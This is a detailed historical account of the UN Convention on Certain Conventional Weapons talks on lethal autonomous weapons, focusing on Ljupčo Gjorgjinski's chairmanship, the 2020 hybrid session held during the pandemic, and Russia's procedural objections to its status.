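# Ljupčo Gjorgjinski and the UN autonomous weapons talks during the COVID-19 pandemic

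## The forum, the consensus rule and what a chair may write

Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski is a diplomat from North Macedonia who chaired the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in 2019, while serving as his country's minister counsellor and acting chargé d'affaires. He also chaired the talks' only session in 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Some delegates attended that session in person in Geneva and others joined online.

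The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose separate protocols restrict or ban particular weapons, such as incendiary weapons. Its member states, the High Contracting Parties, meet every year and hold a larger Review Conference about every five years. They began to discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) informally in 2014. The term broadly covers weapons that select and engage targets without further human action, though states have not agreed a definition. In December 2016 the Fifth Review Conference created a Group of Governmental Experts (the Group) to take the subject further and report back, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2017). All High Contracting Parties are members of the Group. Other states, international organisations, campaigners and academics may attend its meetings, according to the UN disarmament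 office (UNODA) page *Meetings of the Group of Governmental Experts*.

States wanted different things from the Group. By late 2019, 30 of them had called for a treaty ban and several dozen supported some kind of binding legal framework, LeGrone reported for the Arms Control Association. Australia, Israel, Russia and the United States held that international humanitarian law, the existing law on conduct in armed conflict, already covers these weapons and that no further legal measures are needed. *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter by Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, also describes intermediate positions. France and Germany wanted a legally non-binding political declaration, and Portugal proposed a compilation of the law that already applies.

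### The mandate for 2020 and 2021

The High Contracting Parties set the Group's task for the next two years at their meeting in November 2019. Under paragraph 31 of the United Nations' *Rapport final* (2019), the Group would meet for ten days in 2020 and between ten and twenty days in 2021, and the 2020 annual meeting would decide the exact number for 2021. Almost all states had wanted 30 days over the two years. Only Russia insisted on 20, citing the treaty's poor finances, and the range for 2021 was the compromise. The Group had to submit one report to the 2020 annual meeting and another to the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021.

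The required content of the reports is harder to pin down. The Group was to agree on recommendations about the "clarification, consideration and development" of parts of a "normative and operational framework" for LAWS, according to the English wording quoted from the meeting in Acheson's *The CCW is still standing, but to what end?* (2019). It was to draw on its earlier conclusions, the guiding principles described below, and work on the legal, technological and military aspects of the subject. The campaign organisation Article 36 complained in *Struggling for meaning at the CCW* that this left room for initiatives in radically different directions. The complaint seems fair, and that breadth is probably why the wording passed. States that wanted a treaty could read "development" as a step towards one, while states that did not want a treaty had agreed only to discuss aspects of a framework.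 Even so, the word "development" took months to settle. Russia argued that the Group had no right to change its own mandate and that the matter belonged to the Review Conference.

### How the Group produces a text

States applied the Review Conference's rules of procedure to the Group for 2020 and 2021, with the necessary adjustments, and added that the Group would conduct its work and adopt its reports by consensus. The United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) give a fair idea of what such rules contain. Later conferences had their own editions, so details may differ, but the numbering appears stable. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin cite rules 46 to 49 of the 2016 draft on the admission of observers and non-governmental organisations, and the same four rules cover them in the 2006 draft.

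Once it has a mandate, the Group opens its session by adopting an agenda, confirming the rules and settling a programme of work. A state can hold up these decisions, as it can any other. Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019) reported a strong push at the March 2019 opening to remove the clarifying questions that Gjorgjinski had attached to the agenda, on the ground that they would reduce the time for substance, but the questions stayed. At the annual meeting in November 2024, Russia would confirm the rules only if the meeting restricted observers, and the whole meeting was held informally, as Varella (2024) recounted in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*.

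The chair has real powers over debate. Under rule 19, the chair opens and closes meetings, calls on speakers, rules on points of order, puts questions for decision and announces the result. The chair remains under the authority of the conference under the same rule, and any delegate can appeal against a ruling under rule 20. Rule 41 requires speeches in any of the six official languages to be interpreted into the other five.

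The chair then turns the debate into a draft report. Under Rule 30, delegations should normally have proposals in writing, in their working languages, by the day before the discussion, although the chair may relax this for amendments. In practice, many people work on a draft, and it goes through many versions. *Documents from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, a list kept by the disarmament campaign Reaching Critical Will, includes five successive drafts of the conclusions between 19 May and 21 August 2019, followed by three drafts of the full report in the last two days. Gjorgjinski had only seven official days that year, so he added three informal ones. France and others complained that the informal sessions had no interpretation.

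Adoption follows and requires consensus. Rule 34 refers decisions back to Article 8 of the treaty, but a clause in the Group's own mandate requires it to work by consensus. Consensus means that no state formally objects. Unlike unanimity, it does not require every state to agree with every line. In *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, published by the UN disarmament office, Ebo and Prizeman (2026) point out that states often let a text through while recording their reservations.

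Campaigners describe the rule more bluntly. Human Rights Watch's *Countering consensus through humanitarian disarmament* (2021) says it "allows a single country to block a proposal". Both descriptions are accurate, but the rule gives an advantage to states that want a thinner report. They can get a phrase removed by threatening to object, while states that want a fuller report would lose the parts they like if they carried out the same threat. In August 2019 Austria, Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Ecuador and South Africa tried and failed to get the term "human control" back into the draft. They still let the report pass, at 03:08 on the morning after the last scheduled day, according to *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control* (Acheson, 2019).

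In the last step, the Group sends its report to the High Contracting Parties. In November 2019 they "took note" of the report, meaning they acknowledged it without approving it, and separately endorsed the guiding principles. They reserved item 7 of the following year's agenda, the United Nations' *Provisional agenda* (2020), for the Group's next report.

Neither the mandate nor the 2006 rules dealt with remote participation. The mandate placed the meetings in Geneva. States had allowed the dates to change after full consultation with the High Contracting Parties, but they made no similar provision for a change of format. The provision on dates is in a footnote to the meeting schedule that appears in the report's Chinese edition, the United Nations' *最后报告* (2019). Under rule 18, a majority of the states "participating in the Conference" makes a quorum, and the drafters in 2006 had little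 reason to consider whether that included delegates joining by video. The conference could amend or suspend the rules (rules 51 and 52), but only by taking a decision, so a state that objected to online meetings could also object to the change needed to authorise them.

States had a little experience of acting remotely. When the president of the November 2019 meeting left his post early, they chose a successor by silence procedure, in which a written proposal passes unless a state objects before a deadline. They confirmed him when they met in person. Gjorgjinski, who had by then left his own post, presented the Group's report to that meeting in a video message, but neither case was comparable to negotiating a report online.

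### Reports, summaries and working papers

The documents from a session all have UN reference numbers and similar titles, but they differ considerably in authority. An adopted report is the Group's own text. It creates no law, but because no state objected to it, diplomats can treat its wording as what Ebo and Prizeman call "agreed language" and in principle reuse it without negotiating it again, though they note that states sometimes reject wording they once accepted. A chair's summary has only the chair's authority, and because states don't have to approve it, they aren't committed to it. A national working paper commits only the government that submits it, and others can use it to learn what that government wants.

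The 2019 report contained the 11 guiding principles and conclusions on each agenda item. Ten of the principles dated from 2018, when the Group called them "possible". In 2019 the Group dropped that word and added principle (c).

The principles start from the position that international humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons systems and that humans remain responsible for decisions on their use, since "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". States must ensure accountability through a responsible chain of human command, and must determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon. They should make risk assessment part of designing and testing weapons, and consider safeguards against hacking, proliferation and acquisition by terrorists. They should also consider how the technology might help in complying with the law. The remaining principles are that states, in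 their discussions, should not anthropomorphise the technology or hamper its peaceful uses, and that the CCW is an appropriate place to deal with it.

How much weight the principles carried was debatable from the start. The Group affirmed them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", but France and Germany soon presented them as a political declaration. Article 36 (2019) criticised this reframing.

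The 2019 dispute over human control shows how one subject can appear in all three kinds of document. Most states used the term "human control". The United States preferred "human judgement", and Australia argued in a working paper for a "system of control", meaning all the arrangements by which people direct its military capabilities, from design to use. Australia could argue this freely because a working paper doesn't require anyone else's consent.

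The report could not include "human control" as a stand-alone phrase. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin attribute its removal to the insistence of the US delegation, and Acheson names France, Russia and the United Kingdom as vocal objectors too. The Group instead adopted principle (c), under which "human–machine interaction" should ensure that the use of these weapons complies with international law. The quality and extent of that interaction depend on the operational context and the characteristics of the weapon. Governments that insisted on control and those that rejected the word could both accept this principle, because it does not specify how much a human must do or when.

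Gjorgjinski recorded the argument in an addendum, the United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019). He wrote in its first paragraph that it summarised the proceedings "from the Chair's point of view". It has the report's reference number with a suffix but is dated 8 November, more than two months after the Group had finished. In paragraph 19 he recorded that many delegations thought meaningful human control was necessary for compliance with the law, that others questioned whether the term was useful, and that they had reached no shared understanding of it. He did not name countries or say how many held each view, writing only "many", "some" and "several".

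Some of the material in the addendum may have been put there without any state having blocked it. An earlier draft of the report discussed bias in the data used to program weapons and included a warning that this bias "may diminish, perpetuate or amplify social biases, including gender and racial bias". The adopted report kept the mention of biased data but omitted the warning, which appears almost word for word in paragraph 15 of the addendum. Acheson wrote that nobody had objected to the passage and that Ireland and South Africa got no real answer when they asked why it had been removed. Acheson is a campaigner and was critical of the whole process, and a delegation may have objected outside the meeting room. But if the account is right, moving the passage was a drafting decision, and whoever drafts the report has more influence than the consensus rule alone would suggest.

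In paragraph 39, Gjorgjinski distinguished the different degrees of agreement. Four paragraphs of the report had consensus as worded, another four listed points that needed further work, and the points in the second part of his summary had been discussed without reaching consensus. Because even the adopted report included unresolved points, anyone quoting it had to check which paragraph the words came from.

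In the addendum, Gjorgjinski also "strongly encouraged" the High Contracting Parties to include the word "development" in the next mandate, a decision the Group had left to them. They did so a week later. By his own account, there was already strong momentum for including it, so it is hard to say how much his advice mattered. The word had force only once the High Contracting Parties adopted it.

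## From cancelled meetings to the September 2020 hybrid session

The Group had planned to meet in Geneva on 22–26 June and 10–14 August 2020, but the pandemic ruled out the June dates. Reaching Critical Will's *COVID-19* (2021), a running list of postponed disarmament meetings, shows the June session as moved to the August dates. Nakamitsu (2020), the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, reported in *The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs continues to fulfil its mandates* that by 4 June the High Contracting Parties had instead postponed the June session to late September, together with expert meetings on two of the treaty's protocols. The August session was still to go ahead. It did not take place as planned either, and the first session was left with the dates of 21–25 September and the second with 2–6 November.

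The High Contracting Parties were due to hold their annual meeting on 11–13 November and expected a report from the Group. The new calendar would have left delegates two working days between the second session and that meeting, compared with almost three months under the original dates. In the end, the November session did not take place either.

Jānis Kārkliņš, the Latvian ambassador who chaired the Group for the first part of the year, sent delegations a letter on 29 May. The letter appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2020). It probably dealt with the new dates, since Nakamitsu reported them six days later.

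### Written comments and the commonalities paper

Kārkliņš had started a round of written work before anyone knew how many of the scheduled meetings would go ahead. He described it on 1–2 April at an online forum hosted by Germany, for which more than 300 people from 70 countries had registered. According to *Urgency of dealing with autonomous weapons is highlighted in Germany's online forum* (Geyer and Acheson, 2020), he had asked governments for national "commentaries" on how they were putting the 11 guiding principles into practice. He hoped to find what the national approaches had in common and to move from there to an international framework. He also wanted to begin drafting an outcome document in 2020, for adoption in 2021.

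The invitation kept discussion going while the meetings were in doubt, and Laura Bruun, in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's chapter on 2020, presents that as its purpose. But Kārkliņš introduced it in April as his general approach to the year's work, and he might well have asked for comments without a pandemic.

Some participants disliked the exercise. Pamela Moraga of Chile argued at the forum that states had agreed the principles as a minimum to guide the Group's own discussions, and that governments could not and should not "operationalise" them at home. She argued that doing so would treat them as binding rules and as an end in themselves, and would favour states that were developing autonomous weapons over those that wanted to prohibit them in the debate. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2020), a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a treaty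 ban, also wrote that nobody had meant the principles to be an end in themselves, though it thought the request was a useful occasion for states to set out their views. The US delegate at the forum, Amanda Wall, welcomed the request.

In practice states read the invitation broadly. In *'Autonomous' weapons*, an Article 36 review of the submissions, Minor (2020) found that at least 14 commentaries mentioned limits on how long or over what area a weapon could operate, and at least 14 mentioned technical means of control, such as the ability to recall a weapon or have it destroy itself. Switzerland proposed restricting the types of target a system could engage according to its surroundings. The United States proposed conclusions for the Group to adopt, including good practices for the legal review of new weapons. Costa Rica, Mauritius and Panama also sent papers, and Chile itself signed a joint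 one with eight other states. Moraga's worry about the principles' status was reasonable, but the written round was not limited to weapons developers.

Kārkliņš had asked for comments by 1 August, according to Reaching Critical Will's *2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2020). Several came later. Israel and Italy dated theirs 31 August, and the United States dated its comments 1 September.

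Published counts of the submissions differ because they measure different things. Bruun counts 23 commentaries and working papers from 26 states, the Non-Aligned Movement (a large group of mostly developing countries) and civil society organisations, and refers readers to the UN meeting website for all of them. Minor counts 30 papers from states, including some that circulated only by email, which probably explains much of the gap. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Maintaining momentum during the pandemic* (2020) counts governments rather than documents, and gives the figure as "more than 30 countries". It names 28 countries that wrote individually and nine that wrote jointly. Three of the nine, Austria, Brazil and Germany, had also written separately, so the total is 34. None of these figures counts every member of the Non-Aligned Movement as a separate contributor.

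Kārkliņš drew six shared points from this material in his commonalities paper. As Bruun summarises them, states agreed that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that the guiding principles cover a weapon's whole life cycle. They agreed that national measures are needed to ensure lawful use, and that states must pay particular attention to the technology's unusual features when they conduct the legal reviews of new weapons that Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires. They still considered the CCW the appropriate place for the work. They also agreed that they needed to do more to determine "the type and extent of human involvement or control necessary" for compliance with the law.

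Most of this was close to what the Group had adopted in 2019. The point about human involvement is the most informative, because it identifies the question that principle (c) had left open and because, Minor reports, delegates frequently returned to it in September as common ground. The phrase "involvement or control" also allowed governments that disliked the word "control" to see their own position in the sentence. On this point, the states agreed only about what to discuss next. They disagreed even about the purpose of the principles, which Finland and France thought were ready for use at national level, while the Non-Aligned Movement wanted further work on them.

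The paper was a chair's working paper and did not bind any state. UNODA's document list dates it 1 September, while Reaching Critical Will dates it 15 September, which may be the day it circulated. Kārkliņš was no longer the chair on either date.

### A new chair

Gjorgjinski wrote to delegations as the new chair on 27 August, less than four weeks before the session. He knew the subject and the arguments over procedure from his 2019 term. Bruun records that he replaced Kārkliņš but gives no reason. In its opening statement to the session, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), the US delegation thanked him for "stepping in" but did not explain the change either.

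Kārkliņš presented the commonalities paper to the Group as its former chair on the afternoon of 23 September. The recording log in the United Nations' *2020 Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on emerging technologies* (2020) shows that he spoke for 16 minutes and 19 states and Human Rights Watch responded, most of them for two to five minutes. He replied twice. In its *Statement on Commonalities* (2020), Human Rights Watch credited the exercise with "more substantive discussions at the GGE this week", while repeating that the guiding principles were not an end in themselves.

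### How the hybrid session worked

A week before the opening, it was still unclear whether the session would happen. Reaching Critical Will's *September E-News* (2020) warned that disagreement over the format might postpone it again. When the session went ahead, distancing rules limited each delegation to one representative in Room XIX of the Palais des Nations, the UN's headquarters in Geneva. Anyone else who wanted to speak had to do so remotely.

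The session was the first CCW meeting to allow virtual participation. Remote speakers used an online platform called Interprefy and could take part in any of the six UN languages, an improvement on Gjorgjinski's informal meetings of 2019. Article 36 (2020) recounts that Elizabeth Minor addressed the Group through the platform from London on the last day. Ousman Noor of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had spoken from the room on the first day. The session was also the first CCW meeting broadcast live on UN Web TV, so people without a seat or login could follow the debate.

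The Group held ten meetings over the five days. The log for 23 September shows Gjorgjinski calling on speakers one after another, usually with only a few seconds between them. The afternoon meeting lasted nearly three hours, with a break of about 17 minutes. Japan spoke for 19 seconds, the chair for 22, and Japan then began again and spoke for almost three minutes. This looks like a sound or connection problem, though the log does not record a cause. The log lists speakers by country or organisation and does not show who was in the room and who was online. After the break, delegates discussed Gjorgjinski's proposal to appoint friends of the chair and hold informal consultations.

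### The agenda and item 5(f)

The Group appears to have adopted its agenda, which matters because Russia stayed away and later denied that the meeting had any official status. Reaching Critical Will's document page lists an "adopted" agenda and an "adopted" programme of work as well as the drafts. On the last day Minor referred to "the agenda and structure of work adopted by the group as a whole". UNODA lists both texts as official documents, numbered 1 and 2 in the Group's series for 2020, and no longer calls them drafts.

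Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2020) describes the first item of business on 21 September as an "informal exchange on procedural matters, including adoption of agenda", which leaves some doubt about how formal the adoption was. UNODA dates its versions 26 October, a month after the session. An adopted report would normally settle the matter, but the 2020 United Nations disarmament yearbook records that the pandemic prevented the Group from agreeing a substantive report that year. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Diplomatic talks re-convene* (2020) says that the meeting took no decisions. This probably refers to decisions on substance, since adopting an agenda is itself a decision.

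The substantive work came under item 5, which had six parts. The Campaign had expected the same agenda as in 2019, and 5(a) to 5(e) covered familiar topics. Item 5(f) was new and covered consensus recommendations on a normative and operational framework, a task taken directly from the Group's mandate. The US delegation supported adding it but argued that this task should also guide discussion of the other five parts. The delegation also backed Gjorgjinski's plan to keep the items open and adjust the time for each, as the Group had done before.

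Delegates made general statements on the first day, then discussed the six parts in order. The table combines Reaching Critical Will's list of speakers with Bruun's account of the debate.

| Item | Subject | Main day | A question on which states differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5(a) | Challenges to international humanitarian law | Tuesday | Is existing law sufficient? Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States thought so; Brazil and Venezuela did not. |
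| 5(b) | Characteristics of the weapons | Tuesday | Does the Group need a working definition? |
| 5(c) | The human element in the use of force | Wednesday | Should the term be "human control" or "human–machine teaming"? |
| 5(d) | Military applications | Thursday | Would autonomy increase or reduce the danger to civilians? |
| 5(e) | Options for a response | Thursday | Is it time to negotiate a treaty? Austria, Chile and Costa Rica said yes; France, India and the United States were among those opposed. |
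| 5(f) | Consensus recommendations | Friday | Which points do states really share? |

Discussion of item 5(f) took up all of Friday. Chile listed what it saw as the core commonalities, including a need for legally binding rules. Most states welcomed the attempt to find consensus, but not all accepted the list. The new item gave the Group a fixed place on its agenda to discuss recommendations, but one day of discussion was unlikely to produce any in a first session, with another planned for November. Delegates could at least respond to a non-paper, an informal text without official status, which Gjorgjinski had circulated by that Friday.

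### Who took part

The Campaign listed 56 participating states, down by more than a third from the average of 90 at the eight meetings held between 2014 and 2019. Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Areas of Alignment* (2021) also gives 56 and describes them all as parties to the CCW, out of 125. However, the Campaign's list includes Egypt, which had signed the treaty but not joined it, so only 55 of the listed states were parties. The list also omits Latvia, although the UN log records it speaking on 23 September. Perhaps the Campaign did not count Kārkliņš as a national delegate. The total of 56 is accurate to within a state or two.

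The Campaign thought the fall was "most likely due to lack of time as registration opened only days before". This is plausible, because small missions need instructions from their capitals and could not be sure until the last week that the meeting would take place. Germany's entirely online forum in April had attracted registrations from 70 countries, which suggests that meeting online did not in itself deter people. But the comparison is loose, because the forum was informal, its registrants included people from outside government, and registering for an event is easier than taking part.

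The drop from 90 to 56 does not by itself show how the hybrid format affected participation. Late registration, travel restrictions, months of postponements, a dispute over procedure and the overlap with the opening week of high-level meetings at the UN General Assembly could each have kept delegations away. Online access may also have brought in states that would have missed a meeting held only in Geneva. The Campaign's list of states that took part "in-person and/or virtually" does not separate the two groups, so it does not show the format's effect either.

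The number of states attending also does not reflect the size of their delegations. A government with one diplomat listening online counts the same as one that sent a team of lawyers and military officers in 2019. Each delegation could have only one person in the room, which must have affected large teams most. Their other members could follow online, but the attendance figures do not show how many did.

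## Objections to online formats and informal consultations

The September session went ahead without full agreement on its format. Bruun writes that the Group "eventually agreed" to meet in hybrid form, but the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs reports in *The United Nations Disarmament Yearbook* (2021) that one High Contracting Party objected. That party said there was no consensus on how to hold the meeting and that the subject required experts from national capitals to attend in person. The yearbook does not name the party, but both reasons fit what other sources report about Russia.

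### Arguments about the format

According to Bruun, most states, including France and the United States, favoured online and hybrid meetings and stressed the need for flexibility. They also had to meet the Review Conference deadline of December 2021, and by mid-September 2020 the Group had used none of its ten meeting days for the year. Nobody knew when experts could travel to Geneva again.

Pakistan, Russia, South Africa and Venezuela criticised the proposal to continue online or in hybrid form. Bruun attributes two practical concerns to the critics as a group: states had unequal access to technology, and their delegates would be working in different time zones. These concerns can't have applied equally to all four. Morning meetings began soon after 10:00 in Geneva, which was 13:00 in Islamabad and 04:00 in Caracas. Pretoria keeps the same time as Geneva in September, so South Africa was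 presumably worried about technology or about other countries' delegates.

Unequal technology matters more when a body decides by consensus. The chair can return later to a delegate whose connection fails during a debate, but if the connection fails when the chair asks for objections, the state may lose its chance to block a decision. This is a good reason to treat remote negotiation differently from remote discussion, but it was weaker in September, when few people expected decisions on substance.

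Three of the four critics of the format still took part. Reaching Critical Will's list of speakers shows that Pakistan opened the general statements and spoke on all six parts of item 5. Venezuela spoke on five parts and delivered the Non-Aligned Movement's statement on the last day, and South Africa spoke on three parts.

Russia went further than the other critics. It wanted a complete postponement until everyone could meet in person, and before the session it suggested waiting until 2021. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots expected Russia to raise its procedural concerns at the meeting, but Russia stayed away. It had still contributed to the Group's work by sending a written commentary on the guiding principles. Its absence probably made it easier to argue later that the meeting was unofficial, but it also meant that Russia could not influence the debate. Bruun warns against assuming that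 Russia shared the willingness to seek consensus that other delegations showed on the last day.

States' views on the format did not match their views on a treaty. France and the United States, which called a new treaty "premature" according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, wanted the meetings to continue. Pakistan and Venezuela wanted a treaty but criticised the online formats, so their practical complaints were unlikely to be a pretext for delaying one.

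Russia's position is less clear. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs reports that one unnamed party also objected to two other CCW expert meetings the following week, one on explosive remnants of war and the other on mines and improvised explosive devices. At the first, Geneva-based delegates attended in person and only the panellists joined online. If Russia was the objector each time, it opposed remote participation in CCW meetings generally, not just in the talks on autonomous weapons.

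The Conference on Disarmament, another Geneva forum, held no plenary meetings between 10 March and 29 June 2020, after which the UN secretariat provided teleconference systems, according to the United Nations. The Russian Mission in Geneva's *International security and disarmament* (2020) records that on 30 June the Russian delegate thanked the organisers for allowing members to "gather again here at Palais des Nations". The remark fits a preference for meeting in person, though it adds only a little evidence. If that plenary already used the new systems, Russia could also accept some remote participation, at least for an exchange of statements.

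### The proposal of 23 September

Gjorgjinski wanted work to continue between the formal sessions. On the afternoon of 23 September, the Group discussed his proposal to hold informal consultations and appoint friends of the chair. The consultations could not take decisions for the Group, and the friends of the chair were delegates who would each lead consultations on part of the agenda. According to Bruun, Gjorgjinski also suggested three work streams, one legal, one technological and one military, to help the Group develop the guiding principles and consider consensus recommendations. These three subjects came from the Group's mandate. The work streams and the friends of the chair were probably part of one plan, with a friend of the chair leading each stream.

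The plan would have suited the circumstances, since small groups could have met online and prepared material for the November session without using up any of the Group's official days. But delegations had reasons to be wary of informal work. France and others had complained in 2019 about informal meetings without interpretation. A mission with one disarmament diplomat would also have struggled to follow three streams, and might have found in November that others had already settled the wording.

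It is less clear who objected on 23 September, and on what grounds. UN Geneva's recording log shows that the discussion lasted 47 minutes and that Gjorgjinski spoke for about 28 of them, including a 15-minute introduction. Cuba spoke twice, for almost ten minutes in total. Venezuela and Costa Rica each spoke for a little over two minutes, Pakistan for less than two and Austria for one. France spoke twice, for a total of 39 seconds. The Republic of Korea, which Reaching Critical Will's list omits at this point, also spoke twice, for a total of less than a minute.

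The log lists only names and times, so it does not show which of these states opposed the proposal. Cuba made two long statements, which suggests it had more to raise than the others. The second came after Gjorgjinski had spent almost five minutes responding to the first. Cuba may have been objecting or asking how the consultations would work. Venezuela and Pakistan had criticised online meetings, but that does not show what they thought of this plan.

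The work streams did not go ahead in 2020. Bruun gives no reason, though she thought the Group might use them in 2021. In any case, the November session they were meant to prepare for did not take place. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs and the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, a UN think tank, provided a weaker substitute outside the Group by running three webinars from 26 to 28 October on the technological, military and legal aspects of autonomous weapons. Delegates could learn from these, but the format was poorly suited to working out a shared text.

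### Russia's claim that the session had no official status

Russia set out its objection in *The Position on the Status of the Meetings in 2020* (UN reference CCW/2020/2), a paper dated 13 April 2021. *Areas of Alignment*, by Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic, quotes the paper's claim that the September session had "no official status" and reports that Russia objected to the hybrid format. According to Human Rights Watch, the argument began before the paper, in the months after the session, and was already causing trouble in November.

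Russia's case under the rules is stronger than its absence from the session might suggest. The Group needed consensus for all its work, not only its reports, and the High Contracting Parties had never agreed to remote meetings. Russia had stated its opposition before the session, when every High Contracting Party was entitled to a say, so the lack of an objection at the session did not by itself amount to agreement.

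It is also unclear whether the agenda was formally adopted. Reaching Critical Will labels it "adopted", but the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs writes in the yearbook that the Group based its discussions on a "draft agenda" and a "provisional programme of work". The Office may have chosen these words to avoid taking sides.

Still, Russia's conclusion doesn't follow from the lack of agreement on format. The High Contracting Parties had decided by consensus that the Group would meet for ten days in 2020. Postponing everything until 2021 would also have departed from that decision, and Russia had no consensus for it, so the chair had to choose between a session in a disputed format and no session. He held the session in Geneva, on UN premises and with UN interpretation, and the yearbook describes it as a meeting that "the Group convened".

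Rule 18 sets the quorum at a majority of the participating states, or 29 if 56 took part. Human Rights Watch says that "many" delegates attended in person, so there may have been a quorum in the room. In that case, the session was arguably an ordinary meeting with additional speakers online. If too few states had a delegate in the room, the session's validity depended on whether those who joined by video counted toward the quorum.

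By staying away, Russia also gave up the usual ways to challenge a chair it thought was breaking the rules. A delegation must be present to raise a point of order or appeal against the chair's ruling under rule 20. But attending, even to object, might have looked like accepting the format.

On balance, Russia had good grounds for saying that it had not agreed to the hybrid format and that the session could not commit it to anything. The claim that the whole session was unofficial is much weaker. Russia seems to have received no formal reply. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists the Russian paper under April to June but no government paper presented as an answer to it, although some of the national commentaries may touch on the point. Other states had little reason to press the matter, because the session had produced no report for them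 to defend and they needed Russia's consent to the 2021 calendar. Russia later wrote a separate paper on the status of the chair's summary.

### The November postponements

Four CCW meetings due in November 2020 did not take place: the Group's second session, the annual conferences of two protocols, and the annual meeting of the High Contracting Parties. Reaching Critical Will cites "COVID-19 developments" as the reason for postponing the Group's session. Davis, in *Global and regional instruments for conventional arms control*, attributes all four postponements to pandemic restrictions, and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs says the annual meeting was postponed because of limits on in-person meetings. Human Rights Watch says that the disagreement over the status of the September session contributed to the "last-minute postponement" of the November annual meeting and discussion of autonomous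 weapons. The decision does seem to have come late, since the United Nations' provisional agenda for the annual meeting is dated 12 October.

These explanations are compatible. The pandemic explains why states could not fill a conference room in November, but it does not fully explain why they did not hold the annual meeting in hybrid form, as they had the September session, or entirely online. For either format, they would have needed confidence that their decisions would be valid, which Russia disputed. This doubt mattered more for the annual meeting than for the September session because states had to settle dates, office holders and finances at the annual meeting.

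Human Rights Watch is therefore probably right that the dispute played a part. It campaigns for a treaty and has criticized states that hold the process back, but it claims only that the dispute contributed. Its wording also appears to cover the postponement of the Group's own November session, for which Reaching Critical Will and Davis cite only the pandemic. Bruun reports that the session was to wait until health restrictions allowed people to attend in person, the condition Russia had wanted from the beginning.

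Members of another treaty, the Convention on Cluster Munitions, did meet online that same month. The treaty bans weapons that scatter many small bomblets, and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs served as secretariat for its Second Review Conference. The members agreed by silence procedure to split the conference into a virtual part on 25–27 November 2020 and a hybrid part in February 2021. The office counts 76 states at the virtual part, including 16 that had not joined the treaty. The members elected four vice-presidents and approved the 2021 budget and work plan of the treaty's support unit. They left the final decision on extending several countries' deadlines for destroying stockpiles or clearing land to the second part, which Swiss health measures then delayed.

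The example shows that a disarmament conference could take routine decisions online in November 2020 if its members agreed. It is an easier case than the CCW because the conference's members had all accepted a ban and did not include Russia. The officials due to preside over the CCW meetings also tried the silence procedure, consulting states on what the yearbook calls "minimum operational decisions". But any state can block a decision under this written procedure by objecting.

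### Did Russia exploit the procedure?

Bruun writes that debate about formalities largely replaced discussion of the weapons in 2020, and that some states, "Russia in particular", may have used this deliberately to halt the process. Russia had a motive, because given its views it had little to lose if the talks stopped. Its *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) opposed a treaty, called existing law sufficient and said it was premature even to discuss negotiating rules of conduct.

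However, Russia also had a reason to avoid too much delay. In the same paper, it called the CCW an "optimal forum" and said that moving the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive. A stalled Group makes such a move more attractive. On 26 September 2020, the day after the session closed, Austria's foreign minister told the UN General Assembly of plans for an international meeting on the subject in Vienna in 2021 and invited all states to attend.

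Bruun's use of "may" seems about right. The objection suited Russia, but it also had some basis in the rules, and states with quite different aims shared part of it. These facts are consistent with sincere concern, tactical delay, or both.

### The written agreement of April 2021

States finally agreed in writing in April 2021 on a programme of work, the year's meeting dates and the office holders, according to Human Rights Watch. Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, a Belgian ambassador, took over as chair of the Group and wrote to delegations on 26 April. The Group's next formal session opened on 3 August, more than ten months after the September 2020 session closed and less than five months before the Review Conference.

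The new timetable separated online work from official work. Reaching Critical Will's *2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* lists an informal online exchange from 28 June to 5 July, followed by three in-person sessions in Geneva between August and December. This was close to what Russia had asked for in 2020. It is hard to say how much Russia's objection influenced the timetable, because states might have chosen it anyway once travel became easier.

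The number of days also left the old dispute unresolved. The three in-person sessions add up to 20 working days, the most the mandate allowed for 2021 and also the total Russia had wanted for both years together when states negotiated the mandate in 2019. States that considered the September session official could count the 20 days as the maximum for 2021, in addition to five days from 2020. Russia could count them as the full two-year allowance. The match may be a coincidence, but it meant that no state had to concede the point.

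The 2020 annual meeting seems never to have taken place. Reaching Critical Will's *2020 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* says the organisers rescheduled it to 2021, but a table of 2021 CCW meetings from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) shows no separate annual meeting, only the Review Conference on 13–17 December and a preparatory meeting for it. The written agreement appears to have covered the decisions that could not wait.

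### The annual meeting of 2024

Procedural disputes continued after the pandemic, and in November 2024 the High Contracting Parties argued over observers at their meeting in Geneva. Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if non-governmental organisations were limited to attending official plenary meetings, submitting documents and making one informal, "nonpoliticized" statement each after states had finished their discussions. Austria replied that states were there to confirm the rules, not to renegotiate them, and could already deal with politicised statements through points of order. Germany doubted that the meeting had the authority to reinterpret the rules so heavily, and Peru agreed, as Varella recounts.

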